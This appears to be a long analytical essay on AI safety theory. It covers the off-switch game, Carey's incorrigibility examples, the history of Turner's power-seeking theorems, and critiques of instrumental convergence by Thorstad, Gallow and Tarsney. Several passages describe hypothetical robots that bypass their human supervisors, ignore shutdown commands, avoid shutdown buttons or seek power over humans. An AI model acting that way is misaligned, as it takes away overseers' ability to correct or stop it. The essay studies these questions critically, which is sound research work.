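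In the paper's simulations, a robot is most valuable to its users when it is exactly as unsure as the evidence warrants. Extra uncertainty makes it defer more and accomplish less, and the loss is steeper when it has four or eight possible actions instead of one. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, also point out that the theorem leaves out any burden of interrupting the human. In the 0.9 case, waiting for a perfect human gains the robot only 1, so it won't ask if the burden is greater than that. They doubt that anyone would want an assistant that asks permission before it picks up each mug.

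Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, thought that normal distributions and this particular noise formula were often unnatural assumptions, and dropped both. Their robot can have any belief about U, and their human can err at different rates on good and bad actions. They treat a mistaken human as a perfectly rational one who is maximizing −U. Five numbers then settle what the robot does: the probability q that the action is good, its average gain g when good, its average loss l when bad, and her error rates e₊ on good actions and e₋ on bad ones. Waiting is worth

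$$q(1-e_{+})\,g-(1-q)\,e_{-}\,l$$

and the robot prefers acting to waiting exactly when

$$q\,e_{+}\,g>(1-q)(1-e_{-})\,l$$

The robot acts without asking when the good actions its supervisor would wrongly block are worth more than the harm she would rightly prevent. If she is overcautious and blocks half of all good actions and every bad one, she is still worth asking in the 0.6 case, where waiting yields 3 and acting without asking yields 2. In the 0.9 case, waiting yields 4.5 and acting without asking yields 8, so the robot bypasses her.

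These formulas follow the proof by Wängberg and colleagues, because the theorem in their June 2017 version has a misprint. The theorem multiplies the loss by the probability that the human judges bad actions correctly, but the proof uses the probability that she misjudges them. If the human always judged correctly, the misprinted formula would make waiting worth 2 in the worked example, no better than acting, which would contradict the result they were generalizing. No numbers can satisfy the condition for preferring action in the corollary that follows.

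Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, found it counterintuitive to model a confused person as someone who wants the worst outcome, and objected that this robot never learns anything about her preferences. In their version, she first sends the robot a set of comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter she prefers in a risotto, and it fits a statistical model of her tastes before deciding. She errs mostly when two options are almost equally good. They reach the same conclusion as the earlier work, that the robot must be uncertain about her utility to leave the switch alone. Their human is more realistic, but their objection about motives doesn't affect the formula above, which depends only on her error rates.

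### A robot with the wrong model

The quantities above all come from the robot's own beliefs, so the theorem correctly describes what the robot prefers even if those beliefs are badly mistaken. It does not guarantee anything about what happens to the human.

In the 0.9 case, suppose the robot has the odds backwards and the action is really bad with probability 0.9. This mistake is harmless with a human who never errs, because the robot asks her and she stops the action if it is bad. If she errs 15% of the time, the robot considers her too unreliable and acts without asking. Acting is then worth −8 to her on average, while waiting would have been worth −0.5.

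*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a harsher example. Corrigibility is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. An action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. In one game in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the robot believe that the action is worth 2 + 52θ. That is either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so the faulty robot takes the action whatever the human recommends. If θ is 1, she loses 50. This happens in 5% of games, for an average loss of 2.5 per game. She can't gain enough in the other games to make up for it, because no game is worth more than 2 to her.

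Giving her a shutdown command doesn't help, because this robot decides for itself whether to obey. It is uncertain about θ, but shutdown isn't the better choice at any value of θ it considers. It also assumes that she occasionally makes mistakes, so it can dismiss the command as one of them. In the terms of the off-switch theorem, the robot assigns zero probability to U < 0, so any human error is enough to make it go ahead. Carey's example is therefore consistent with the theorem, because the robot fails the theorem's condition even though its designers deliberately made it uncertain about θ.

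Carey also tried some repairs:

- If the designers force the robot to obey the command, the human can earn 0.9 on average. However, a faulty robot that can avoid the place where the button works will do so.
- If they pay it generously for shutting down, it shuts down even when it is working properly.
- If they pay it exactly what it would have earned by continuing, it accepts shutdown when avoiding the button costs a little, and evades shutdown when avoiding the button brings a small benefit.

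Carey concluded that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He wanted shutdown to depend on one small module that engineers can verify, rather than on the whole prior and reward function being right. That seems to me like sound engineering, but his examples show how hard it is to stop the rest of the system from working around such a module.

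## How criticism changed the power-seeking paper before it was accepted

The off-switch game examines the argument for self-preservation in one small situation. Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, wanted to prove instrumental convergence, the general thesis that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same means. By his own later account, he spent the summer of 2019 in Berkeley determined to prove it, though he did not yet have the right definitions and could not imagine what the final theorems would be. He was still working on it on September 26, when the famous researchers argued on Facebook about the coffee robot. He wished he had been months further along so that he could have sent them a paper.

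Mathematicians often start from the conclusion they want, and they risk adjusting the definitions until they can prove something. Turner did much of his adjusting in public. He posted the first version of the paper in December 2019 and the seventh on June 1, 2021, and in between he argued with readers on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites. NeurIPS accepted the paper later in 2021 as a spotlight, a label for papers the conference wants to highlight.

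### What moved between the versions

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines POWER as a measure of an agent's general ability to achieve goals. The POWER of a state is how well an agent can do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. A companion post, Turner's *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (2019), explains POWER with a small game. An agent can take candy now, or wait a turn and then choose between chocolate and a hug. It keeps its choice forever. Each state has a random reward between 0 and 1.

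Suppose an agent can take candy now, or wait and then choose between two other endings. A very patient agent cares only about where it ends up. Each of the three endings is best for a third of the reward functions, so waiting is best for two thirds of them. Waiting also leads to more POWER, because if rewards are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the better of two averages 2/3, while the reward for candy averages 1/2.

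This supplied the set of scenarios missing from Zador's "measure 0" guess in the Facebook thread. Turner pointed out that Zador, like the paper, was estimating the probability that an action is optimal, but with "scenarios" in place of reward functions.

The early versions assumed that rewards were independent and identically distributed (IID), as if someone rolled the same die once for every state. Turner accepted that realistic tasks aren't like this. If only candy ever carries a reward, for example, waiting is pointless. The seventh version dropped the assumption and instead compared any reward function with its orbit, which is all the reward functions that result from reassigning its rewards among the states. The orbit of the candy-only function includes one that rewards only chocolate and one that rewards only the hug, and both favour waiting. The new abstract could therefore claim a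 result for "most prior beliefs" about the agent's reward function. Turner had also extended the theorems to environments with randomness.

The paper's claims about power narrowed as its theorems became broader. The second version stated that a theorem "answers yes, optimal farsighted agents will usually acquire resources", but in the seventh version this was only a conjecture extrapolated from the results. The remaining claims were mostly about survival. This was a large retreat, because acquiring resources was Bostrom's most far-reaching example of a convergent means.

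The claims about real systems also became more cautious. In a 2020 draft, Turner and colleagues wrote that a theorem "suggests that most RL [reinforcement learning] agents acting in the real world" have optimal policies that seek power. In the sixth version, they warned that learned policies are rarely optimal and that the results "do not mathematically prove" that superintelligent agents will seek power. In the seventh, they added that agents in many real tasks can't observe the whole state.

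In his informal companion post, Turner still concluded that avoiding shutdown is convergently instrumental in any MDP that represents a real-world task and contains a shutdown state. Readers who learned about the work through the post would have come away with a stronger claim than the paper made.

### A result its author had misread

In his original post, Turner wrote without qualification that optimal policies tend to seek power. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, and Rohin Shah, who became a coauthor, told him that he had misinterpreted one of his results. He corrected the post and published an explanation. The error was in his plain-English restatement of a theorem, not in the proof, and it came before anyone had drawn a conclusion about real AI.

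Turner wondered whether another result could save the general claim, but found a counterexample. An agent in state 1 can go up to state 2, where it has no further choices, or right to state 3, where it still has a choice. State 3 offers more power by any reasonable definition. The rewards are IID with cumulative distribution F(x) = x² on [0, 1], which makes high rewards more common than low ones, and the discount rate is 0.12. Turner and colleagues put the probability that going up is optimal at about 91%.

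That number is too high. At a discount rate of 0.12, the rewards after the next state add at most 0.12/0.88, or about 0.14, to the comparison in total. The agent therefore goes right whenever state 3's reward exceeds state 2's by more than 0.14. When the two rewards are drawn independently from this distribution, that happens about 34% of the time, so going up can be optimal for at most 66% of reward functions.

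However, a counterexample only needs a probability above 50%, and one exists. If the path to the right passes through state 3 and one more state before a permanent choice between two others, while state 2 just repeats, going up is optimal with probability 50.9%. Seeking power therefore isn't always more likely to be optimal, though the margin in this example is small.

The post now states sufficient conditions for power-seeking to be more probable. Other readers also examined its reasoning:

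- A commenter called ESRogs asked about a claim that a move with more than twice the power of another is more likely to be optimal. Where did the 2 come from? Turner explained it with a tax in which everyone pays between 50 cents and $1. If the west of a city pays $99 and the east pays $1, the west has at least 99 people and the east at most 2. He concluded that the west has at least 44.5 times as many people, though 99 divided by 2 is 49.5, and he later withdrew the comment.
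- Another commenter suspected that the two central notions were almost the same. If reward functions are tournaments, POWER is like a player's average result and optimality probability is like the number of tournaments the player wins. Naturally, winners tend to have good averages. Turner agreed with most of this, but noted that neither quantity guarantees the other.
- Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher and later a coauthor, asked what was doing the "converging" in instrumental convergence, since optimal policies involve no limiting process. Turner rewrote the paper around the term "robustly instrumental". The term didn't catch on, and he restored the old one in the post.

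The second comment is the most fundamental, because a correct proof adds little evidence for the informal thesis if the definitions nearly guarantee the conclusion. The counterexample partly answers this comment by showing that the conclusion can be false under those definitions.

### Two good reviews and a bad one

In a comment under *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner reported that an earlier submission had received two extremely positive NeurIPS reviews and one very negative one. He wrote that the negative review "pointed out real shortcomings that have since been rectified". The submission was presumably to the 2020 conference, since a draft from that year includes a broader-impact statement, which NeurIPS had just begun to require.

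Turner didn't identify the shortcomings, so it's unclear from his summary whether the reviewer objected to the proofs, the definitions or the safety claim. He described the two favourable reviewers as "quite persuaded", but didn't say whether the theorems or the danger had persuaded them. His summary does show that a hostile conference review led to fixes that he thought worthwhile. The 2021 reviewers can't have prompted any of the changes described above, because the seventh version appeared before NeurIPS had decided whether to accept the paper.

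Turner's report was a reply to a commenter called Ofer, presumably the Ofer Givoli thanked for feedback in both the post and the paper. Someone else had praised the work for making instrumental convergence rigorous enough to withstand outside scrutiny. Ofer answered that the idea was simple, yet the paper was still incomprehensible after hours of reading. Turner replied that most readers had understood the important parts, and that he had already rewritten the paper dramatically. He did not plan to send the arguments to LeCun and the other sceptics until the work had passed peer review.

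### A world with no parts

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, reviewed the post for LessWrong's annual look back at its best writing. He thought POWER was a basically correct notion of power, but he objected to the MDP, and so to the translation step.

An unstructured MDP represents the whole world at each moment as a single state with no separate parts. A state in which the agent owns one factory and a state in which it owns two are just different states, and the model contains no factories to count. Wentworth said this makes it hard to express resources, competition between agents for the same resources, and which parts of the world an agent controls or cares about. Any action that changes anything moves the agent to a new state, so the model has no built-in notion of a small change.

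Wentworth suggested using a network of variables with some decision points. His example was a strategy video game, in which players create, move and destroy units and buildings. Over a long game, most of those details stop mattering, and the amounts of a few resources determine what each side can do. Players who want to control anything later must therefore compete for those resources now. More generally, he proposed that only a handful of the variables near an agent affect anything far away, and that agents with distant goals will compete for them. This describes resources as a feature of the world, without first mentioning anyone's goals.

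Turner began his reply by conceding that Wentworth was right. He then compared his theorems to the Sylow theorems in algebra, which let anyone who knows how many elements a group has deduce something about its internal structure. Similarly, anyone who knows enough about the graph of states can use his results to deduce which actions seek POWER. He thought both kinds of theorem were worth having even when that information is missing. He also found it appealing that POWER depends only on how the environment behaves, not on how someone divides a state into features.

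Wentworth's objection probably explains why the claim about resources was hard to keep as a theorem. Conference reviewers have little reason to raise this objection, since finite MDPs are standard in reinforcement learning theory.

### Adding a log of the agent's actions

Shortly before the seventh version appeared, Ofer raised a different problem with the translation. Any environment can be given a harmless log of every action the agent has taken, with nothing else changed. Different histories then never lead to the same state, so the graph of states becomes a tree that branches forever. If the agent always has the same number of actions, the tree ahead looks identical from every state. With IID rewards, every state then has the same POWER, so no action can increase it.

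Turner agreed that most goals defined over the enlarged set of states don't encourage any particular behaviour, because a reward function can now use the log to favour any sequence of actions. But he argued that people wouldn't choose an agent's goals at random from all the possible ones. He also thought the log was artificial, since it would have to keep recording the agent's choices after someone had blown the agent up. Ofer gave a more ordinary example, a robot in a room with a security camera whose footage is part of the state. Turner objected that a destroyed robot can't affect the footage, but called the example interesting.

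Turner's defence is reasonable as a claim about the goals people would actually give a machine, but it weakens the theorems' appeal, which was that they covered most reward functions, whatever people happened to want. If the result depends on leaving out goals that concern the log, someone has to judge which goals are realistic, and the argument becomes partly informal again. Dropping the IID assumption doesn't avoid this, because reassigning rewards among the enlarged states still treats every log entry as something an agent might care about. The log example also qualifies Turner's reply to Wentworth, because POWER depends on what someone counts as a state, even if it doesn't depend on how they divide a state into features.

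### The one-way street

After the seventh version came out, Ofer reported having spent probably more than 40 hours reading, discussing and thinking about the paper's various versions. By Ofer's count, its main theorems depended on about 19 non-trivial definitions. Ofer wanted a reasonably simple description of the environments in which optimal policies tend to seek power, and a reason to care about those environments. Ofer also advised against using the paper for outreach, even if NeurIPS or ICML accepted it, and especially against citing it as a formal proof of a core alignment argument.

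Turner disagreed with nearly all of this. He wrote that he had already hedged his claims more carefully than most work he could recall, and that he did not want to hedge further unless someone found a specific oversight. He added that the advice about citation would have been useful a year earlier, when the paper was very different.

Ofer then described a car on a one-way street. The street has five states in a row. In each of the first four, the car can stay or move on, and it can never go back. The last state stands for shutdown. With IID rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a very patient agent, the numbers are as follows:

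| Current state | Reward functions that favour moving on | POWER if it stays | POWER if it moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 67% | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Staying always preserves more POWER, because it keeps every later state available. But in the first three states, moving on is optimal for most reward functions, because the best state is probably further down the street. Optimal policies in this environment therefore tend to give up POWER.

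Turner answered that the example supported him, since most optimal policies avoid the final state. He was right about that, because only one reward function in five makes shutdown the best place to stop. Asked why the theory's environments were interesting, he compared the theory to a hammer he had already bought and used regularly. Ofer replied that the question was about the abstract's claim that optimal policies seek power, and asked which condition of the theorem the street violated.

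This time Turner called it a good question and gave a general rule for comparing two actions by the long-run outcomes available after each. If the outcomes after one action match a subset of those after the other, and the two sets have no outcome in common, the action with more outcomes tends to be optimal and to seek power. On the street the sets overlap, because a car that stays can still reach everything a car moving on can reach. Turner admitted that the paper didn't state this rule and agreed that the omission needed fixing.

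Turner also explained the omission. A dead agent can't do anything else, so death and survival never share outcomes. Focusing on survival therefore let him satisfy the condition "without my having to use limited page space explaining the nuances". This is unusually direct evidence that a conference's format influenced what a safety paper emphasized, though it is only one remark. Turner might well have featured shutdown anyway, since it had been the standard example since Omohundro's chess robot. Readers could easily have taken the prominence of shutdown as a finding about its importance, when it was prominent partly because it was quick to explain.

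### A random ghost and a vase

The paper used Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze, to show that optimal policies tend to avoid immediate death. Ofer changed the example so that a ghost moves at random. If Pac-Man dies, the game is certain to stay in a single "game over" state, but if he survives, no policy can guarantee any particular final state, because the state includes the ghost's position.

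The theorem requires the outcomes of the two actions to match exactly after the states are relabelled. With three possible final states, the outcome of dying might be (1, 0, 0), where the first state is certain, and an outcome of surviving might be (0, ½, ½). Relabelling only reorders these numbers, so it can't turn a 1 into two halves. The condition therefore fails, and the theorem doesn't prove that most optimal policies avoid the ghost. Most may still avoid it, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

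Ofer asked for an example of an environment with randomness at every step to which the main claim did apply. Turner discussed a different example in reply and didn't provide the kind Ofer had asked for. The theorems formally cover random environments, but if their conditions almost never hold there, the derivation applies much less widely than that coverage suggests.

The other example was a room with a vase. The paper suggested that optimal policies tend not to break the vase, because breaking it removes options. Ofer objected that for every reward function that favours an intact vase, swapping "intact" and "broken" gives one that favours a broken vase, so it can't be true that most reward functions favour preserving it. Turner replied that he had meant only that most agents won't break it immediately, but Ofer didn't accept that either.

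A robot in a short corridor shows how the two claims differ. The robot takes two steps and then stops for good, and it can break the vase on either step. Every combination of position and vase state has its own IID reward. If the robot is very patient, half of all reward functions favour ending up with a broken vase, as Ofer's swap implies. Half of those favour breaking it on the first step and half on the second, so only a quarter of all reward functions favour breaking it immediately, which supports Turner. If the first step were the robot's only chance, however, the figure would be half, and the tendency would disappear. Ofer's argument was about whether the vase ends up broken and Turner's was about whether the robot breaks it immediately, and the paper's sentence about the vase didn't make clear which it meant.

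Another participant in the thread gave the kind of description Ofer had wanted, of environments where one action leads to more long-run behaviours than another. This description leaves out the requirement that the two actions lead to non-overlapping sets of behaviours, so the one-way street would satisfy it.

In a comment on Turner's post, ryan_b had argued that it was hard to interest other AI researchers in these risks without anything rigorous to build on or criticize. Even if the formalism had a critical flaw, ryan_b wrote, being able to spot it would be "a big step forward". The one-way street supports this, because its five-state diagram exposed a missing condition that Turner could then state exactly. But the person who drew the diagram had spent a working week on the paper, far more than a conference can expect of a reviewer.

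## Whether the power-seeking theorems tell us anything about trained AI systems

Ofer's objections were about which environments the theorems cover. But the theorems describe optimal policies, so even a reader who accepts every condition still has to connect them to the systems that companies train. Turner himself gave the most damaging verdict on that step in May 2023, about a year and a half after the conference, in a notice at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He still found the post beautiful and "correct in its narrow technical claims", but now considered it "practically irrelevant to alignment". He expected it to harm readers' intuitions unless they had already absorbed a later post, where he argues that reward is not what a trained system is trying to get.

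### Reward as a training signal

In the 2021 paper, the reward function defines the agent's goal. In actual reinforcement learning, reward is a number the training algorithm uses to adjust the system, strengthening whatever led to rewarded actions. The trained system's goals, if it has any, depend on what was strengthened.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad cites an agent that learned to open chests with keys in a simple game. In levels with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. An optimal policy for a reward based on chests would pick up only the keys it needed, so anyone who used that policy to predict this agent's behavior would have been wrong.

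Turner says he has since added disclaimers about this to the 2021 paper, which he thinks make it "at least passable". The first sentence of the abstract also differs between versions. On the NeurIPS website, it describes agents seeking power "in pursuit of the objectives we specify for them". The preprint instead says "in pursuit of their objectives", which allows for a system whose goals differ from the ones its designers specified.

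Turner is less critical of the sequel to *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the assumption that agents behave optimally with retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing its parameters, such as its reward function, can redirect it to many different outcomes.

The game with candy, chocolate and a hug shows why this is enough. Suppose a noisy agent values one ending at 1 and the other two at 0, and chooses each ending with probability proportional to e raised to its value. If its favourite is candy, it takes candy 58% of the time. If its favourite is chocolate or the hug, it waits 79% of the time. It is therefore more likely to wait in two of the three settings, the same two in which a perfect optimizer waits. An agent that always chose its least favourite ending would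 also wait in two settings out of three.

Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to learned policies in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, and warn that retargetable training procedures may eventually produce agents that seek power over humans. Turner thinks he repeated his mistake about reward in this paper, but less badly, and that the paper "actually has a shot of being applicable to realistic agents". He also thinks it is informative about systems that make decisions based on, say, how many diamonds or paperclips will result. But whenever he imagined publicizing the paper, he felt that would "just make it worse", because he considers the usual worries about utility maximization subtly misguided.

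### Spherical cows

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had made many of these points to Turner earlier in a comment thread. Ngo thought it was misguided to reason about optimal policies at all. If a human's neurons were arranged in the best possible way for reproductive fitness, he argued, that person would probably know vast amounts at birth, but we can't infer anything from this about how people behave. He compared an optimal policy to a cheat sheet, which can look like skill in very simple cases.

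Turner replied that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to the optimal policy. In a footnote, he conceded that the proofs he knew of covered only algorithms that keep a separate entry for every state, and that "no one uses those for real stuff". His main defence was a comparison with physics, where someone who starts with a spherical cow and then works out which differences from real cows matter is better off than someone who refuses to think about spherical cows. Ngo answered that Turner's simplification was so extreme that it produced the result itself. In his version of the analogy, Turner could make the cow spherical only by giving it infinite weight, so the hill was falling into the cow when the cow seemed to be rolling downhill.

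Turner had an argument for agents that fall short of optimal. Most goals are better served if the agent stays on, and people can see this without calculating an optimal policy, so a reasonably intelligent machine should see it too. This answers the complaint about optimality well, and the 2022 theorem supports it by showing that the count doesn't depend on the agent choosing optimally.

It doesn't answer Ngo's other point, about where goals come from. Instrumental convergence concerns the goals a system has learned, and these may be distributed very differently from reward functions. If neural networks easily become agents that follow rules and rarely become agents that plan for consequences, training on almost any reward function would produce a system with no instrumental goals. Turner agreed that this was important. He later added to the thread that Ngo had been right about optimal policies,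 and that failing to listen was "a serious error" that had made his own work much less impactful.

Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, nevertheless cite the 2021 paper for a formal statement of instrumental convergence. They summarize it as a proof that optimal policies for random reward functions tend to move to high-power states in a wide class of environments. Their summary does not mention that one of them thought optimal policies were the wrong thing to study.

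### Goals that fit the training record

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) models the goals an agent learns in training. It defines the training-compatible goal set as all goals consistent with the rewards the agent received in training, and assumes that the agent learns one of them. The agent then faces a new situation where it can either shut down or avoid shutdown. Under some simplifying assumptions, Krakovna and Kramar prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

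Intuitively, training leaves much of an agent's goal undetermined. Suppose the agent never visited ten states in training, one of which is being switched off. Rearranging the values a goal gives those ten states doesn't change how well the goal fits the training record. If the ten values are all different, being off has the highest of the ten in only a tenth of the arrangements.

This partly answers the objection about reward, since the agent's goal no longer has to be the reward function. But the agent must still have a goal, and any claim about what is likely requires some way of weighting the goals that fit its training record. Training may heavily favour some of them. A system that learned from examples to accept correction might well extend that to a switch it had never seen, even though the opposite goal fits the record equally well.

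### From useful power to disempowered humans

Thorstad's paper examines how much instrumental convergence has to establish before it supports an argument for catastrophe. He takes the argument from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who breaks it into six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
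3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. This will scale to the disempowerment of all humanity.
6. That would be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith and others use instrumental convergence to support the claims about the difficulty of alignment and about power-seeking. Thorstad points out that people use the term for three different theses. Goal Realization is the thesis that some things, such as power, would help achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the thesis that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

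In his definition, Bostrom infers Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization. Thorstad objects that this inference fails for ordinary people. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Carlsmith's argument depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the strongest of the three claims.

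One informal argument that AI agents would disempower humanity is that developers will deploy misaligned agents, and that misaligned agents would go that far. But an agent that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is already misaligned. The argument needs an agent that places little value on avoiding human disempowerment, or that values something else enough to outweigh it. Thorstad thinks language models make such extreme failures less plausible. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, a scenario adapted from Russell. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because answering a direct question in a chat is very different from working through a long task unsupervised.

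Thorstad's first objection is that the 2021 theorems replace the premise that an agent would try to disempower humanity with a claim about shutdown. That claim matters if an agent is already trying to disempower humanity and people want to stop it, but the theorems don't show that an agent would try. Turner and colleagues connect the two only through their conjecture about resources, which they expected agents to gather at others' expense.

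Thorstad considers two defenses of that conjecture. The first is that agents might take resources to keep their options open, but getting rid of humans could also close options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with. The second is that the theorems already show agents seeking power, but an agent that wants to save the whales could also seek POWER.

He is right about the gap, and Turner and colleagues largely admit it in their 2021 paper. They write that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why policies that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

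### Counting sheep

Thorstad's best-known example challenges the theorem's counting argument. It replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move among freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

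A small example shows how much the result depends on the number of states each option offers. Suppose a very patient agent can either switch off, which is one state, or stay on and settle in any of nine others. Being off is best in 10% of the ways to assign ten different rewards to these states. If 90 dream states replace the single "off" state, one of them is best in 90/99, or about 91%, of the ways to assign 99 different rewards.

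Thorstad says this leaves Turner and colleagues with two options. They can accept that most agents would choose Dreamland, in which case engineers have an easy fix and the threat isn't durable. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are all much the same and value them accordingly. But then we can no longer predict what the agent will do by counting states, which was the reason for expecting it to avoid shutdown.

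Dreamland would make a poor safety measure. A robot that wants coffee can't get any in Dreamland, so it has as much reason to stay out as to stay switched on. But this reply relies on the robot's actual goal, as Omohundro's argument about his chess robot did, and doesn't use the theorem. Dreamland shows that the theorem's result depends on how someone divides the world into states, as Ofer's log of actions had already shown.

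Thorstad also asks what we can learn about any one agent from a count over reassigned rewards. Suppose an agent assigns a value of 3 to being off, 2 to the states in one room and 1 to those in another. It will shut down. It might not if the values of "off" and another state were swapped, but it acts on the values it has. The count matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with the swapped values.

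He uses himself as a comparison, choosing how to treat an old lady at a crossing. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to assign those four values to the four acts, 18 make one of the crimes the act he values most. Adding more crimes to the list would raise that share without making him any more dangerous. His upbringing made some values far more likely than others, and he expects training to do the same for an intelligent machine.

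Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They explain in a footnote that "most" gives every reassignment equal weight, although in practice some may be more likely than others. In the discussion, they acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking. That may be true, but it is Carlsmith's claim about the difficulty of alignment, which a count of reassignments doesn't measure.

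The theorems are still a reason to doubt that a machine will resist shutdown only if someone programs it to. In the environments they cover, resistance can follow from goals that have nothing to do with survival. But the theorems don't establish how often real training produces goals that lead to resistance.

Thorstad's earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), raises further objections. One is that the models assume agents wise enough to overpower humanity, yet describe them with simple tools that psychologists consider inadequate for human thought. The paper also separates the function that training rewards from whatever the system learns to optimize internally, which is close to the distinction that changed Turner's mind.

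### Desires drawn at random

Suppose we grant what Thorstad disputes, and treat a machine's goals as a random draw. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what a perfectly rational agent, whom he calls Sia, would then do. D(W) measures how much she wants the world to turn out as W. Before we know her desires, every world has the same expected value, high and low values are equally likely, and her desire for one world tells us nothing about her desire for another. She chooses the act A with the highest expected utility:

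$$EU(A)=\sum_{W}P_A(W)\,D(W)$$

where P_A(W) is the probability of W if she does A. Gallow also assumes that each world includes a record of which act she chose. He considers this the realistic case, because an agent that loves calculating digits of π might mind taking time off to conquer anyone.

On these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. With three or more acts, a bias appears. If desires follow the same normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then the standard deviation of EU(A) is

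$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_{W}P_A(W)^2}$$

An act's expected utility varies most when its result is certain, so acts with certain results are more likely to rank first (and also last). The effect can be small. If one act has a certain result and two others are each a fair coin flip between two worlds, Sia picks the certain one about 37% of the time and each of the others about 32%. Gallow also proves that each of n acts has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, which is 25% for three acts.

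When decisions come in sequence, he finds two more biases. One is that Sia tends to keep her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between a and b, or change them in a way that will make her choose a. If the values of the three resulting worlds come from the same distribution, keeping her desires is best two times out of three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes the general principle that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

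Sia also tends to make choices that lead to more choices. This agrees with Turner's candy game, and Gallow has a similar example with prizes. But he denies that this tendency is a bias towards survival, and uses Russian roulette to show why. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger, with a 1 in 6 chance of dying. If she lives, she gets the same choice again.

Suppose there are at most two rounds, and each of the five possible endings has a value drawn from the same normal distribution. If Sia works out in advance what she would choose later, she plays the first round about 64% of the time. She places no special value on being alive, but surviving the first round gives her a second choice. In the standard shutdown examples, staying alive and keeping options open go together because of how the environments are built.

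Gallow therefore calls Bostrom's thesis mostly false, and thinks we need empirical work to find out what future systems will want. His independence assumption deserves as much scrutiny as Turner's counting. An agent that wants paperclips probably wants them however it gets them, so its desires for many different worlds would be correlated.

### When power does predict behaviour

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney replies to both Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's argument. He doesn't assume that desires for different outcomes are independent, or that the agent adds up rewards over time as in an MDP. He defines an agent's power as the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. If one position offers every lottery that a second position offers, plus some more, an agent with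 random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the second's lotteries in every direction, then with probability 1 the agent will choose the first and accept some risk to get there.

Tarsney applies this to survival. A dead agent faces a single lottery, and a living one could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, so being alive offers at least as much. This argument works only if an agent can reach the same outcome by more than one route. If what the agent did counts as part of the outcome, as it does for Gallow, then being dead and doing nothing never lead to the same outcome, and neither agent's options include the other's. Whether survival is a convergent goal therefore depends partly on whether an agent cares how an outcome came about, which the mathematics can't settle.

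He also proves a limit on his own approach, since no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four outcomes, and one position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely, while another lets it raise any one to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one worthless prefers the first position, because ruling out the worthless outcome is worth 1 and raising a perfect one is worth 5/6. If the agent likes just one outcome, it prefers the second position, which is worth 1/2 to it, compared with 1/3 for the first. Which position is more popular therefore depends on which kind of agent is more common.

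The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No expected utility maximizer can do better, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be informative about an AI with a good chance of taking over completely, but it may reveal little about one that has to coexist with powerful rivals. Even absolute power needn't disadvantage anyone else. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would defer to anyone who asked for a different topping, every one of them has absolute power over the pizza. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

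*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by not using a distribution over goals. It derives directly from premises about an agent's persistence that human override is a disadvantage to the agent, whatever its final goal. It concedes that the size of the disadvantage is an open question. The size matters a great deal, because an agent might regard override as a disadvantage and still accept it as one among many.

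### What language models have done

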